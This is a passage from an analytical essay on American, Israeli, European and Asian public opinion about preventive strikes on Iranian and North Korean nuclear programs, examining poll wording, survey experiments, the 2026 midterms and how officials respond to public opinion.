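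The poll's design can't establish what caused the rise, though the rise seems to support the view that people back force against a program they fear. The same people answered twice, and all of them read the extra information before answering again. Some people change their answer when a pollster repeats a question with a new fact, because they assume the fact is supposed to matter. Others may have answered carelessly the first time and thought harder the second. A control group would have shown how many people change their minds for reasons like these.

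It also isn't clear what people learned from the added sentence. News reports had described the nuclear targets for days, so many respondents must already have known about them. Saying that the strikes hit only enrichment sites also reassured people that the United States hadn't bombed cities or tried to overthrow the government. In the formula, a reminder of the nuclear danger raises q, while a reassurance about the limits of the attack lowers c. A government planning a strike would want to know which effect mattered, because it could emphasize the danger before any attack but could promise limits only if it meant to keep them.

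The Tyson Group could have run a much better test with the same number of people by asking half of them the plain question and the other half the version about enrichment. A gap of more than about six points between the groups would then have been too large to attribute to chance.

The Tyson Group had also recently worked for Elon Musk's political committee when it supported Trump's re-election. The results could still be accurate, and some were unwelcome to the White House. For example, 45 percent of respondents believed the strikes had not made the country safer, while 36 percent believed they had. But a pollster chooses which fact to give respondents before asking them the question again. A pollster who worked for Democrats might have told them that Iran could rebuild the sites, and support might have fallen.

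In the later Reagan survey, 60 percent backed the strikes on nuclear facilities, which suggests that the majority in the Tyson Group's poll was not a fluke. Mentioning the nuclear target probably adds some support, but less than the Tyson Group measured, since some of the people who switched would have done so anyway.

### Wider war or quick end

By November 2026, majorities of Americans apparently supported both escalating the war and ending it immediately. In the Reagan survey, 55 percent supported a larger air and naval campaign without American ground troops in Iran, and 40 percent opposed it. Even among people who disapproved of the military actions so far, 34 percent supported expanding them. But Madhyamam's *Poll: 55% of US Voters Want Iran War to End* reports a University of Maryland and Ipsos poll in which 55 percent wanted to end the war now, even on terms unfavorable to the United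 States.

The results differ mainly because the polls offered different choices. Respondents to the Reagan survey judged a single proposal, which included a promise not to send ground troops. Respondents to the Maryland poll had three options, and only 18 percent picked escalation, while 21 percent wanted to keep up the present effort to win more concessions. Someone who would accept a bigger air campaign may still prefer peace when a pollster offers both. This is consistent with the Reagan survey, in which 58 percent also rated ending the conflict quickly as extremely or very important, even if the country failed to achieve key goals.

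Polls on ground troops follow the same pattern. In June 2025 CNN found that only 9 percent of Americans favored sending ground troops into Iran, while 68 percent were opposed and the rest were unsure. In the November 2026 Reagan survey, 45 percent supported sending "a limited number" for missions against nuclear facilities, and 51 percent were opposed. The polls were taken seventeen months apart, with a war in between, so attitudes may have changed. But the second question also specified a small force and a nuclear target, and it left few people undecided, all of which tend to raise support. When the Reagan survey described a large force for a sustained campaign, support fell to 34 percent.

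In the Reagan poll, 55 percent supported more bombing, while in the Maryland poll, 55 percent favored stopping, so the president's staff and opponents could each truthfully claim majority support. The Maryland poll is the better guide to what Americans wanted because it gave respondents alternatives, as any real decision does. The Reagan poll better indicates what they might have tolerated.

### Publics closer to the danger and farther from it

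Israelis supported attacking Iran far more than Americans did. During the June 2025 war, the Israel Democracy Institute found that roughly 70 percent of Israelis backed the attack, including more than 80 percent of Jewish Israelis but only about one in ten Arab citizens. Fear could help explain the high overall support, because Iran had already fired missiles at Israel and its leaders had long called for the country's destruction. But it explains the gap between Jewish and Arab citizens less well, since Iranian missiles threatened both groups. Whether people facing this danger supported an attack seems to have depended on their identity and their trust in the government.

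The experiment by Tomz and Weeks offers a rough baseline for Europe. In it, 34 percent of Britons favored striking a nondemocracy, compared with 53 percent of Americans. American approval in polls on the actual strikes was mostly 9 to 19 points lower than in the experiment. If British support fell by as much, between 15 and 25 percent of Britons would have backed a real strike. This is a guess from an old experiment and can't replace a poll, but it suggests that an American president who wanted European countries to join a strike would find even less public support there than at home.

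### The 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day that "the reason we lost is the war". Trump called Vance's assessment "largely true" but said he would have done nothing differently, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war, Israel ties* (2026). Trump had earlier been more guarded, saying that people understood the importance of what he had done, according to Business Today's *'Part of it was Iran, but...'*.

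Surveys of voters support a weaker version of Vance's claim. In ABC News' voter poll, 62 percent thought that using force against Iran was the wrong decision, and 34 percent called the war crucial to their vote. More voters said the same of the cost of living (49 percent) and government corruption (55 percent). Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* reports 74 percent, but that figure combines voters who called the war a crucial factor with those who called it a major one. CBS News (2026) put the economy first in its account of the exit polls. Most voters said that inflation was a hardship, and more said their finances had worsened over two years than had said so in the previous election.

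None of these polls can show how many seats the Republicans lost because of the war. Many voters who call the war crucial would have voted the same way without it. Suppose 34 of every 100 voters call the war crucial, and 27 of those 34 are Democrats who would have voted Democratic anyway. The war could then have changed the votes of at most the other seven. It could also have kept some Republicans from voting, which no survey of people who voted can measure. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

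The economy and the war are also hard to separate, because the war raised the price of fuel. A voter angry about gasoline might name the cost of living and never mention Iran. If so, the 34 percent understates the war's effect, though counting loyal Democrats overstates it. A YouGov poll from before the election, reported by UA.News, is a more direct measure. In it, 44 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed the war, 13 percent said more likely, and 26 percent said it would make little difference. People are poor judges of their own reasons for voting, but a ratio of more than three to one makes it very unlikely that the war helped Republicans.

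This result suggests that a leader can lose support by carrying out a threat, which matters for later threats. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, declared that Americans had "said NO TO WAR". But later that month, Trump talked of a new campaign in 2027. He cannot run for president again, so the voters' verdict may restrain his party more than him.

### How the three views fared

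Most Americans feared an Iranian bomb, but that fear did not produce a majority for an attack. In November 2026, 73 percent still said that preventing an Iranian bomb mattered to their country's security and prosperity. One explanation is that Americans did not expect the bombing to work, and the polls support it. Days after the June 2025 raid, Telhami found that 30 percent of Americans thought it had made an Iranian bomb less likely, and another 30 percent thought it had made one more likely. In November 2026, only 28 percent believed that the war had reduced Iran's ability to build a bomb, according to Madhyamam. In the formula's terms, s was low, and in many people's minds it was probably negative. The view that people will back force against a program they fear can therefore be defended only if it takes into account what they expect a strike to achieve. Those expectations followed party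 lines. After the raid, 55 percent of Republicans thought it had made a bomb less likely, while 52 percent of Democrats thought it had made one more likely.

Most Americans resisted striking first, as some had expected, but most Republicans supported the strikes. In a June 2025 Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should stay out of military action in the Middle East unless it was directly threatened. In a CNN poll, 39 percent said the government had not tried hard enough at diplomacy, while 32 percent said it had. Opposition appeared from the first day of polling, before the fighting had harmed most Americans. Among Republicans in the Ipsos poll, 57 percent agreed with the rule about direct threats and 69 percent supported the strikes, so at least 26 percent must have done both. Some may have thought that Iran did threaten the country directly. If so, the principle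 offered Iran little protection, because a president can always describe a program as a direct threat.

The third view, that people follow their leaders, best explains those Republicans. Most of them opposed military action on the eve of the war in June 2025, and within two weeks most approved of it. The questions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a reversal. The view does not explain how everyone else responded. There was no visible rally effect in 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* notes that approval was below 40 percent from the start, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts. Trump could persuade his own party but lost most independents, whom a president needs for a majority.

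This also limits the claim that polls taken before an attack reveal little about opinion afterward. They were a poor guide to what Republicans would think once Trump had acted, but a fair guide to national opinion, since Americans opposed military action beforehand and most polls found them opposed afterward. An Iranian official who read those polls in June 2025 would have been right about American opinion but wrong to conclude that the United States would not bomb Iran.

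## Whether support survives when the target can strike back

Iran retaliated against the American attacks by firing missiles at bases and closing a strait. It could not destroy an American city, but North Korea might be able to. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and can already hit South Korea and Japan with nuclear missiles, according to CFR Education's *North Korean Nuclear Threat (NSC)*. In 2017 it tested missiles with the range to reach the United States. That year the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next* reported that experts overwhelmingly expected even a limited war to escalate and kill tens if not hundreds of thousands of people on the peninsula, including Americans.

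The c in the earlier formula is therefore far higher for a strike on North Korea than for one on Iran. Americans fear the two programs about equally. In February 2026, 51 percent were very or extremely concerned about North Korea's nuclear program, 3 points more than about Iran's (AP-NORC 2026). Even with similar levels of concern, it is hard to use North Korea to measure how much the expected cost of a strike reduces support for it, because the warheads that could punish an attacker also make the program frightening. A bigger arsenal raises q and L as well as c.

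### The contradictory polls of 2017

In September 2017, after a summer of North Korean missile tests and President Trump's threat of "fire and fury", Gallup found that 58 percent of Americans would favor military action if economic and diplomatic efforts failed. Xinhua's *Most Americans oppose preemptive strike on DPRK* (2017) reports that 67 percent told the *Washington Post* and ABC News that month that the United States should strike only if North Korea attacked first. If the same people had answered both polls, at least a quarter would have backed military action in one and ruled out striking first in the other.

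Gallup asked people to suppose that peaceful means had failed. Half of its respondents thought peaceful means could still work, and 43 percent of them favored military action anyway, compared with 75 percent of those who doubted that diplomacy could work. More than a third of the 58 percent who favored military action were therefore endorsing it in a situation they thought avoidable. The *Post* and ABC made respondents think about who would start the war, which Gallup did not mention.

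The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found much less support. In its *North Korea Now Seen Top Threat Facing United States* (2017), 40 percent favored airstrikes on nuclear production facilities and 28 percent favored sending troops to destroy them. The Council named a specific act and offered other policies, including tougher sanctions, which 76 percent supported. *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino 2019) contrasts this poll with Gallup's and dates both to September, but the Council finished interviewing on July 19, before Trump's threat and North Korea's largest nuclear test. Those events may account for part of the gap.

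Pollsters had been asking similar questions since the first crisis over the program, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *51% Would Back Force Over N. Korea A-Arms* (1993). PIPA, a polling program at the University of Maryland, reports its own results and those of two other polls from early 2003 in *Americans on North Korea* (2003). The most recent figure comes from Friedhoff's *Americans Ready to Engage North Korea, Continue to Support US-South Korea Ties* (2025). The table paraphrases each question.

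| Poll | Date | What respondents considered | Percent in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Dec. 1993 | Force against suspected weapons sites if North Korea keeps refusing inspections | 51 |
| Time/CNN | Jan. 2003 | Destroying nuclear facilities together with the UN if North Korea is making bomb material | 62 |
| Gallup | Jan. 2003 | Military action if economic and diplomatic efforts fail | 47 |
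| Los Angeles Times | Feb. 2003 | Military action if diplomacy fails | 37 |
| PIPA | Feb. 2003 | "Moving toward" military action if economic and diplomatic efforts fail | 54 |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | June–July 2017 | Airstrikes on nuclear production facilities | 40 |
| CNN | Aug. 2017 | Military action in response to weapons that could reach the US mainland | 50 |
| Gallup | Sept. 2017 | Military action if economic and diplomatic efforts fail | 58 |
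| Friedhoff | July 2025 | Military action to force North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons | 32 |

Only Gallup's question appears twice, in 2003 and 2017. Support rose by 11 points between those years, while North Korea tested six nuclear weapons. If the prospect of retaliation determined opinion, support should have fallen. The rise came from Republicans (59 to 82 percent) and independents (41 to 56), while support among Democrats slipped from 41 to 37. Gallup suggested that Republicans may have been echoing Trump, which fits the view that people follow their leaders. The share of Americans calling the program a critical threat also rose, from 55 percent in 2015 to 75 percent in 2017.

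That share had dropped to 49 percent by July 2025, although North Korea had kept improving its missiles and warheads. On the Chicago Council's newer question, support for military action fell from 35 percent in 2021 to 24 percent in August 2024, then rose to 32 percent a month after the American raid on Iran.

Americans are much more supportive of using force to prevent proliferation in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* (2025) reports that 72 percent were willing to use troops to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The comparison with North Korea is imperfect because it already has such weapons, but the 40-point gap suggests that many people stop supporting force when the target can strike back.

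### An experiment that spelled out the deaths

Few of these pollsters told respondents how many people might die. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino did. In February 2019 the polling firm YouGov gave 3,000 Americans a fictional news article in which North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States. Officials in Washington were debating a large preventive airstrike to destroy its nuclear forces. Respondents fell at random into six groups, each of which read a different version:

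- A conventional strike had a 90 percent chance of success. If it failed, North Korea could retaliate only against American troops in the region and South Korea, killing up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans.
- The odds were the same, but retaliation could also hit three American cities and kill another 300,000 Americans.
- The conventional strike had only a 50 percent chance of success, with the American cities again at risk.
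- A nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and would kill 15,000 North Koreans, the same number as the conventional strikes.
- A nuclear strike with the same odds would kill 1.1 million North Koreans, a million of them civilians.
- North Korea had also attacked an American warship, killing 46 sailors.

Each respondent compared one kind of strike with not striking, so nobody chose between conventional and nuclear weapons. Respondents said whether they preferred to strike and then whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway.

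In all five versions without the attack on the ship, most people preferred not to strike. When the chance of success dropped from 90 to 50 percent, the share who preferred a conventional strike fell from 41 to 23 percent, the lowest share in the experiment.

Support did not fall when the expected death toll rose. With a 10 percent chance of failure, adding the three cities raised the expected number of American deaths from at most 1,350 to at most 31,350, about 23 times as many. Support rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Haworth and colleagues suggest that the threat to American cities made a North Korean attack seem more likely and therefore made striking seem more urgent. One respondent reasoned that a strike carried a 10 percent risk of retaliation, while waiting made a future attack certain.

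Overall support for a nuclear strike also did not change significantly when the hypothetical North Korean death toll rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. Preference for the strike fell from 26 to 7 percent among people who oppose the death penalty and rose from 38 to 49 percent among those who favor it, though the rise was not statistically significant.

Timothy Rich, a political scientist at Western Kentucky University, ran a smaller experiment in October 2017. He surveyed 1,035 Americans online and told some of them that a war could kill or wound 20,000 Koreans a day. In The Diplomat's *What Do Americans Think About War With North Korea* (2017), he reports that opposition to a military response rose whether the casualties were North Korean, South Korean or both. Rich compared people who read about casualties with people who didn't, while everyone in the larger experiment read about deaths and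 only the number varied. The two results are compatible if a reminder that people will die puts some voters off and the exact figure adds little. Rich's result is the weaker of the two because his sample did not represent the country.

### How much the first blow matters

In 2017 Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute, a think tank, argued in War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that Americans who would kill masses of civilians in a war Iran had started might balk if their own country struck first. The warship version of the North Korean scenario can test this. After the attack on the ship, 52 percent preferred a massive conventional strike, although the article they read reminded them that North Korea could retaliate against the United States and South Korea, compared with 41 percent who preferred an unprovoked strike with good odds. Reluctance to strike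 first accounts for at most about 11 points of this gap, since some of it probably comes from greater fear of a country that has just attacked.

Other surveys show the same pattern. In 2025 the Chicago Council found that 52 percent would use American troops to defend South Korea against a North Korean invasion, 20 points more than would use force to disarm the North. In a survey from August and September 2026, 71 percent supported defending the South, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed*, though respondents apparently had no "unsure" option. North Korea has the same warheads in either case, and a war that began with an invasion could easily be bloodier, so fear of retaliation can't be the only reason Americans hesitate to strike first. They may also think deterrence works. In the 2019 experiment, 63 percent said the threat of devastating retaliation could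 keep Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, from using nuclear weapons.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

*A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (38 North, 2019) argues that the fictional article offered a false choice between attacking now and being attacked later. Respondents read that military action would probably be less effective in the future, but nothing about diplomacy or why Kim would start a war that would destroy his own regime. The critique also warns that answers about North Korea change with the news. Both points are fair, and the omissions probably raised support for a strike. If so, the finding that a majority opposed a strike is more reliable than the estimate of how many favored one.

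The survey's odds of success were also generous. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, has said that no airstrike could destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons, because nobody knows where they all are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2017 that only a ground invasion could do so with certainty. The version with a 50 percent chance of success, which 23 percent of respondents preferred, is therefore more realistic, though even those odds may be too high.

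Many Americans don't know this. When the article gave no odds, a third of respondents thought a conventional strike had at least a 75 percent chance of eliminating all the weapons. And 74 percent thought American defenses could likely shoot down three incoming nuclear missiles, though few experts share that confidence. People who thought the strike very likely to work were three times as likely to prefer it. A president who exaggerated the odds could therefore gain support, though it might not last if the strike failed.

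When the strike had only a 50 percent chance of success, 44 percent of Trump's supporters still preferred it, compared with 8 percent of everyone else.

### What a leader gains by acting first

The nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans produced the widest reported gap between preference and approval. Of all respondents, 33 percent preferred it, but 50 percent would approve if the president ordered it. So at least 17 percent of respondents, or about a quarter of those who didn't prefer the strike, would approve of it anyway.

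Haworth and colleagues attribute the gap to the rally effect. "Deference to the president" may be a better term, because nothing had happened in the survey for people to rally around. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since someone who has just declined to strike may feel free to approve of the president ordering one. Asking a separate group only the approval question would have shown how much the order mattered.

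A leader who strikes without warning might thus begin with the support of half the country instead of a third. That support would be fragile, because respondents approved of an order before they knew whether North Korea had retaliated, and a one-in-ten chance of failure would be harder to accept after a city had been destroyed. Approval of a real strike may also be lower than approval of a hypothetical one, as it was with Iran, where there was no risk of nuclear retaliation.

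The extra approval that follows a strike order is little help to a leader who wants to threaten a strike without carrying it out, because by then the threat has already failed. A threat has to be public, so opponents can argue against it for weeks while most voters would still rather not attack.

### The neighbors who would bear the retaliation

In the first version of the scenario, a failed strike could kill more than 20 South Koreans for every American. *Under the Umbrella* (Allison, Herzog and Ko, 2022) surveyed people in the countries at risk, showing 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans a realistic emergency alert about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Few people in any of the three countries wanted to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support rose if North Korea had used a nuclear weapon first, but remained limited. Americans were no more eager for nuclear retaliation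 when the attack killed American troops stationed in the allied country.

Those respondents were judging a response to an attack that had already happened. If most Japanese and South Koreans reject nuclear retaliation even then, they are very unlikely to want a preventive nuclear strike, though they might feel differently about conventional bombs. On force in general, Gallup International's *North Korea Crisis* (2017) reports "little desire for military response" among 17,107 people polled in autumn 2017, but that summary combines all 14 countries surveyed, including Japan and South Korea.

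South Koreans seemed calmer than Americans that September. Reuters' *Most South Koreans doubt the North will start a war* (2017) reports that, days after the North's largest nuclear test, 58 percent saw no possibility that it would start a war, while 37 percent thought it would. But 60 percent in the same Gallup Korea survey wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and 68 percent in another poll that month wanted American tactical nuclear weapons back in the South, according to the National Interest (2017). People who want a stronger deterrent are not necessarily against a strike, but they appear to expect deterrence to keep the peace. Israelis, who also live within range of an enemy's missiles, mostly backed attacking Iran in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

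Allied objections can also reduce a president's support at home. In PIPA's 2003 poll, 54 percent favored moving toward military action, but support fell to 37 percent if South Korea was opposed, which it was. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the pollsters seem to have put the new condition to the same people who had just answered.

### A target such as China

None of these studies asked about bombing China, which has nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, so support for such a strike can only be inferred. In the North Korean scenarios, the bombs were meant to destroy the weapons North Korea could use to retaliate, so success protected American cities. The main difference is that a strike on a Chinese data center would leave all of China's missiles in place. Even if the strike succeeded, Americans would have to rely on China's leaders to hold back.

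That suggests support closer to the 23 percent in the pessimistic version of the experiment than to the 41 percent in the optimistic one. But voters might see a strike as less dangerous if they expect China to respond with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, since a nuclear reply would invite China's own destruction. Greater fear of China probably wouldn't make up for the lost support. In the 2026 survey that asked about defending South Korea, 37 percent of Americans called China a critical threat and 30 percent said the same of North Korea (Lee 2026, *미국인 75% "동맹, 미국에 이익"*). The figure for China had been 48 percent a year earlier.

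A reasonable guess is that a fifth to a third of Americans would prefer such a strike if asked beforehand, and that somewhat more would approve once a president had ordered it. The guess could be badly wrong if leaders of both parties called Chinese AI a danger to national survival, or if China had already attacked someone.

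## Whether officials heed their own public and read an adversary's

A few dozen officials decide whether to bomb a weapons plant, so a poll can affect the decision only through them. Officials at home may approve or reject a strike because of what they think voters want. Officials in the threatened country may use the same poll to judge whether an attack is likely. Researchers have tested both possibilities on legislators and government employees, although the experiments closest to this subject use scenarios in which the enemy has already attacked.

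### Whether officials think like citizens

Most of the experiments so far surveyed ordinary citizens. If officials react very differently to the same facts, those results are a poor guide to what they would decide.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on citizens and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much each change of wording moved the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the effects differed significantly in 39 of his 162 comparisons. With that many tests, about eight would look significant by chance even if elites and citizens reacted identically. After a correction for this, 19 remained significant, or about 12 percent.

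Kertzer also compared the opinions of American foreign policy leaders with those of the public in twelve surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences rather than to elites' domain-specific expertise". The post goes further and concludes that elites argue from the biases of their class. That doesn't follow so easily, because a trait such as education is partly a measure of what people know.

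Guntermann and Lenz confirmed both results but found a weakness in the one about experiments. Only 28 of the wording changes had a significant effect on citizens, and only 30 had one on elites. Citizens and elites will look alike whenever neither group responds to a change. For 63 percent of the 30 changes that affected elites, the effect on citizens was significantly different. That figure is probably too high, because selecting changes with large effects on elites also selects some that looked large by chance. A survey experiment on citizens therefore gives a reasonable but shaky first guess about how officials would respond.

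Elites and citizens do seem to differ on nuclear weapons. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, cite several studies that found significant gaps between the two groups, and note that elites have been strongly averse to nuclear use even when it offered a major military advantage. It is much less clear whether officials are also more reluctant than citizens to carry out a preventive strike with conventional bombs.

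Academic experts were at odds with the Trump administration on Iran. The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll surveyed Middle East scholars from February 19 to March 11, 2026, and about a third of the answers came after the war began. Ninety-four percent thought the administration's approach was making war with Iran more likely. The share who called a new nuclear deal under Trump "very unlikely" rose from 26 percent in the days before the war to 62 percent afterward. These are forecasts, and a scholar could expect a war and still favor it. The start of the war during the survey also suggests how little expert opinion influences policy.

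### What leaders think the public wants

Officials can follow public opinion only if they know what it is. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has surveyed both the public and "opinion leaders", a group that includes congressional aides, executive branch officials, academics, journalists, think tank experts and heads of interest groups. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses seven of these paired surveys from 2004 to 2024. Leaders estimated what share of Americans held a given view, and the paper compares their estimates with the public's actual answers on 24 questions.

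The estimates had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual public opinion, compared with at least 0.57 in similar studies of domestic issues. Leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In 2020, for example, 91 percent overestimated how many Americans wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO. Even leaders who favored an active foreign policy underestimated how many citizens agreed with them.

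In a 2018 experiment, Kertzer and colleagues asked 588 leaders and 1,000 citizens about sending American troops to push an invading army out of another country. Half read that NATO supported the intervention and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised the public's backing by 19 points, but leaders estimated an increase of only 4. Leaders underestimated the public's support by 43 points when NATO supported the intervention and by 28 points when NATO opposed it. Citizens also underestimated other citizens' support, but by about 15 points less than leaders did in each case.

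Leaders who held the isolationist stereotype most strongly made the largest errors, while experience in government made little difference. The researchers suspect that presidents share the stereotype. They cite John Bolton, a former national security adviser, who wrote that Trump routinely mentioned his supporters' aversion to foreign interventions.

The sample has limits. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) emailed more than 6,300 people in 2018, and fewer than one in ten answered, according to *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy Supplementary Appendix*. The congressional group was made up of aides, not members of Congress. The scenario involved driving out an invader, the kind of war that Jentleson thought Americans support most readily. None of the 24 questions was about an attack on a weapons program. On Iran, a leader who assumed that most Americans wanted to stay out would have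 been roughly right.

An adversary faces a harder problem than the officials do, because to predict their decision it has to know what they believe about public opinion, and it can't learn that from published polls. Suppose 60 percent of voters would back a strike but the president's advisers believe that only 35 percent would. A foreign government that trusts the polls will think the public backs the threat, while the advisers are telling the president that a strike would be political suicide.

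### War powers votes in Congress

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives Congress a way to order an end to hostilities it has not authorized. On June 27, 2025, six days after the American raid on Iran, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further hostilities. Rand Paul was the only Republican to vote for it, and John Fetterman was the only Democrat to vote against it. In the first week of the 2026 war, the Senate defeated a similar resolution by the same margin, and the House defeated its own by 219 to 212.

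Most Americans opposed the strikes in both years, so a Congress that followed national polls would have passed all three resolutions. The votes look more responsive when compared with opinion inside each party. In Quinnipiac University's *Voters 51* (2025), a poll completed three days before the 2025 vote, Republican voters supported joining the strikes by 81 to 15 percent and Democratic voters opposed it by 75 to 15 percent. Senators voted with their party's voters but were more united than those voters were. About one in seven Republican voters opposed the strikes, but only one of the 53 Republican senators voted for the resolution.

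The senators may have been following their voters, or the voters may have been following Trump, as the polls on Iran suggest most Republicans did. A war powers vote is also an imperfect measure of what a senator thinks of a strike, because a senator could approve of the June raid and still want Congress to decide on the next one. A ceasefire had already begun by the time of the 2025 vote, so the vote had little practical effect. A resolution would also not have bound Trump unless two thirds of both houses voted to override his veto. Congress passed a resolution on Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed it and the Senate failed to override him.

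The votes fit Saunders's argument that a president has to satisfy insiders more than voters. Trump needed only his own party's legislators, and he kept nearly all of them.

### Israeli legislators and a raid into Lebanon

Researchers can't separate the effect of public opinion from the effects of party, ideology and the facts of the crisis by studying votes in Congress, but they can with an experiment if legislators agree to take part. For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) recruited 87 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for such an experiment.

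*Supplementary Information For “Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies”* contains the text of the scenario. In it, ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take civilians hostage. The Israeli army catches some, but others escape into Lebanon, and several soldiers are wounded. The government is considering sending special forces and planes to attack the terrorists' bases there. The security establishment is divided. Supporters say a raid would deter future attacks, while opponents say soldiers would die and a larger war might start.

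Half of the legislators then read that the public strongly supported a raid, that more than 75 percent of voters wanted one, and that citizens were demonstrating for it and writing to their representatives. The other half read a matching description of strong public opposition. Support for the raid was 16 points higher among legislators who read that the public favored it.

With about 43 legislators reading each version, the standard error of that difference is close to 11 points, so the result alone could easily be due to chance. It is believable because other researchers found nearly the same effect elsewhere. Smetana and colleagues report that Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found a 19-point effect among British members of parliament judging military patrols in the South China Sea. Erik Lin-Greenberg found a 15-point effect among American military officers considering an operation in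 Somalia.

To learn why legislators would respond to public opinion, Tomz and colleagues asked the Knesset members what would happen if a government went to war against strong public opposition, or stayed out of a war that the public strongly supported. The members rated how likely the government was to drop in the polls, have trouble passing its other policies, lose seats and fall. They expected defying the public to damage the government politically. Fear of that damage is a plausible reason for the 16-point difference, but the researchers did not randomize it, and they could not rule out that legislators simply think a democracy should do what its people want.

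The sample makes the motive harder to identify. Three quarters of the respondents had already left the Knesset, so most had no coming election to worry about. But they knew how governments decide, since 43 percent had been ministers or deputy ministers.

Citizens can also shape decisions about war by electing the leaders who make them. Tomz and colleagues tested this by showing Israelis pairs of invented political parties, and Americans pairs of invented candidates, whose features varied at random. The Israeli parties ranged from definitely dovish to definitely hawkish, and they also differed in economic and religious policy, size, and their leader's sex and experience. Security policy influenced people's choices about as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than the leader's personal traits. So even a president who ignores the polls on one strike may have been elected by voters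 who wanted someone with his general outlook.

The scenario differs from a preventive strike because the terrorists had already attacked. It also included a 75 percent majority, street protests and many letters all favoring the same action, and few governments face that much public pressure over a foreign enrichment plant.

### Advising a leader on nuclear weapons

Smetana and colleagues ran a harder test by studying decisions to use nuclear weapons, where they assumed officials would be most likely to disregard the public. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 103 sitting British members of parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. They recruited the employees, who worked in policy roles, through an online survey platform. These employees were closer to real decisions than ordinary citizens are, though most probably worked far below the top of government.

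Each participant played the national security adviser and read memos, made to look classified, about three crises. In the first, Iran was planning to attack troops from the participant's country, the United States or Britain, in the Middle East. The president or prime minister warned publicly that any use of chemical weapons would bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran fired missiles with nerve agents anyway, killing 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The government was split over whether to hit Iranian military sites with a few nuclear missiles, which had a high chance of destroying the chemical stockpile but would do significant collateral damage, or with many conventional missiles, which had a moderate chance of success and would do less collateral damage.

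The memo also contained an invented poll from before the attack. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, while others read that 81 percent opposed it. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers mostly fell between those of the other two groups.

In the second crisis, North Korea had fired nuclear missiles at an American or British aircraft carrier group and at the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. Participants again chose between nuclear and conventional strikes, and the poll showed 83 percent either for or against nuclear use. The third crisis was a war between India and Pakistan, and participants only judged what India would do.

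The table gives results for the Iranian and Indian crises. Each cell shows the percentage who called the outcome likely, first when the poll showed public opposition and then when it showed support.

| Participants | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expected their own leader to prefer one | Expected India's leader to prefer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34 → 57 | 48 → 67 | 61 → 82 |
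| UK government employees | 26 → 42 | 37 → 59 | 58 → 83 |
| UK members of parliament | 19 → 35 | 23 → 36 | 64 → 77 |

On Iran, a supportive public raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike by 16 points in both British groups and by 23 points among the Americans. The effects on government employees are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on the advice of members of parliament just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), which is unsurprising with only about 50 people reading each version. There is little evidence that a poll changed what members of parliament expected of the prime minister (p = 0.38).

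Public opinion counted for less against North Korea. A supportive public raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike by 9 to 11 points but barely changed what members of parliament expected of their leader. Only the British government employees changed their answers significantly, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* also reports. Smetana and colleagues suggest that once an enemy has used a nuclear weapon, military needs crowd out domestic politics. That may be right, but the study doesn't show that officials would ignore the public in such a crisis, because an effect of 10 points is easy to miss when only about 140 people read each version.

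If public opinion matters less the worse the provocation, it should matter most for a strike on a program that has provoked nobody. But this inference rests on two scenarios that also differ in other ways. North Korea, unlike Iran, could respond with more nuclear weapons, and the death toll in the Korean crisis was about four times as high. In both crises, participants were also choosing between ways to retaliate. An adviser considering a preventive strike could instead choose to wait, and a poll might more easily push him toward that option.

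### How outsiders judged India's threat

Most research on public opinion and war examines whether leaders listen to their own voters. The Indian scenario concerns another country's voters, which makes it the closest experimental evidence on how a target might interpret an adversary's polls.

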